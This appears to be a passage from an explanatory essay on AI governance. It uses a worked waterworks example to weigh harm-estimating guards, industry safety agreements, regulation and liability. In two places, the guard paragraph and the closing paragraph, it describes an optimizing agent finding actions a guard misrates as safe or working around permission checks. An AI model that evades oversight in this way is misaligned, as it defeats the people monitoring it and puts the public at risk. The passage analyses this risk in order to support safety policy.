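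They also propose using Scientist AI as a guard for companies that go on building agents. It could estimate the chance that an agent's next action will do harm and block the action if the risk is too high. The waterworks could set the threshold at 1 per cent and leave its profit system otherwise unchanged. A company would probably find this easier to adopt than a new kind of agent, since it could keep the product it already sells. But the guard would be another limit on an optimizer, which would still have an incentive to find profitable actions that the guard wrongly rated as safe.

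### Agreements, rules and liability

Companies that want to be safer but fear falling behind competitors could agree to change together. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the idea. In the example of the waterworks suppliers, each company gains 1 million a year if all of them switch to maintainers, but each can gain another 1 million by cheating. If inspectors catch a quarter of cheats, the fine must be more than 4 million to deter cheating.

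*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies agreements of this kind in a version of the race model. Before a race, two companies can promise each other to develop safely. If either refuses, there is no penalty for unsafe work. If a company signs and then breaks its promise, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down. A cautious company can therefore work safely when its rival signs and keep up its speed when its rival refuses, so refusing doesn't give the rival an easy win. Han and colleagues concluded that such commitments led to good outcomes for society in all the short races they considered.

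They argue that companies should be free to refuse because punishing every risky project can do harm. In the model, when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent, faster development is better for everyone. A law that required a maintainer in every video game would similarly burden developers for very little protection. But in the main version of the model, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk. If a failure could poison a city, the residents would have good reason to object to an agreement that the supplier could refuse.

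Regulation can bind companies that refuse to join an agreement. If a law required every supplier of waterworks systems to use a maintainer, none would be at a disadvantage to a rival with an optimizer, and each would gain the same 1 million a year as under a perfect agreement. However, the regulator would need to tell the designs apart. It can inspect a record of actions to see whether an agent asked permission every ten steps, but it would find it much harder to establish that a trained system would stop at a 0.8 per cent risk in conditions that nobody has tested. Regulators are therefore likely to find limits easier to enforce than maintainer designs. A national law would also leave foreign suppliers free to sell optimizers in other countries.

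Liability can change one company's decision even if its rivals do nothing. Suppose a disaster would cause 150 million of damage and the supplier now expects to pay 50 million of it. If courts made it pay for all the damage, cutting the yearly chance of disaster from 3 to 1 per cent would be worth 3 million a year to the supplier instead of 1 million. The maintainer's total gains would rise to 5 million, against costs of 4 million, so the supplier would switch. This works only if victims can show what caused the damage and the company has enough money to pay. Compulsory insurance would help ensure the money was available by making the supplier pay premiums in advance. An insurer that charged the expected damage would charge 4.5 million a year for the optimizer and 1.5 million for the maintainer, but insurers have no long record of AI disasters to estimate those chances from.

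Even if the supplier were fully liable, it might not switch to a maintainer. Suppose it could add permission checks to its optimizer for 1 million a year, without losing customers, and cut the chance of disaster to 1.5 per cent. The checks would save 2.25 million in expected damages, for a net gain of 1.25 million. Switching to the maintainer would gain only 1 million, so the supplier would keep its optimizer and add the checks. If a more capable optimizer found ways around the checks and the chance of disaster rose to 2 per cent, their net gain would fall to 0.5 million, and the maintainer would be the better choice.
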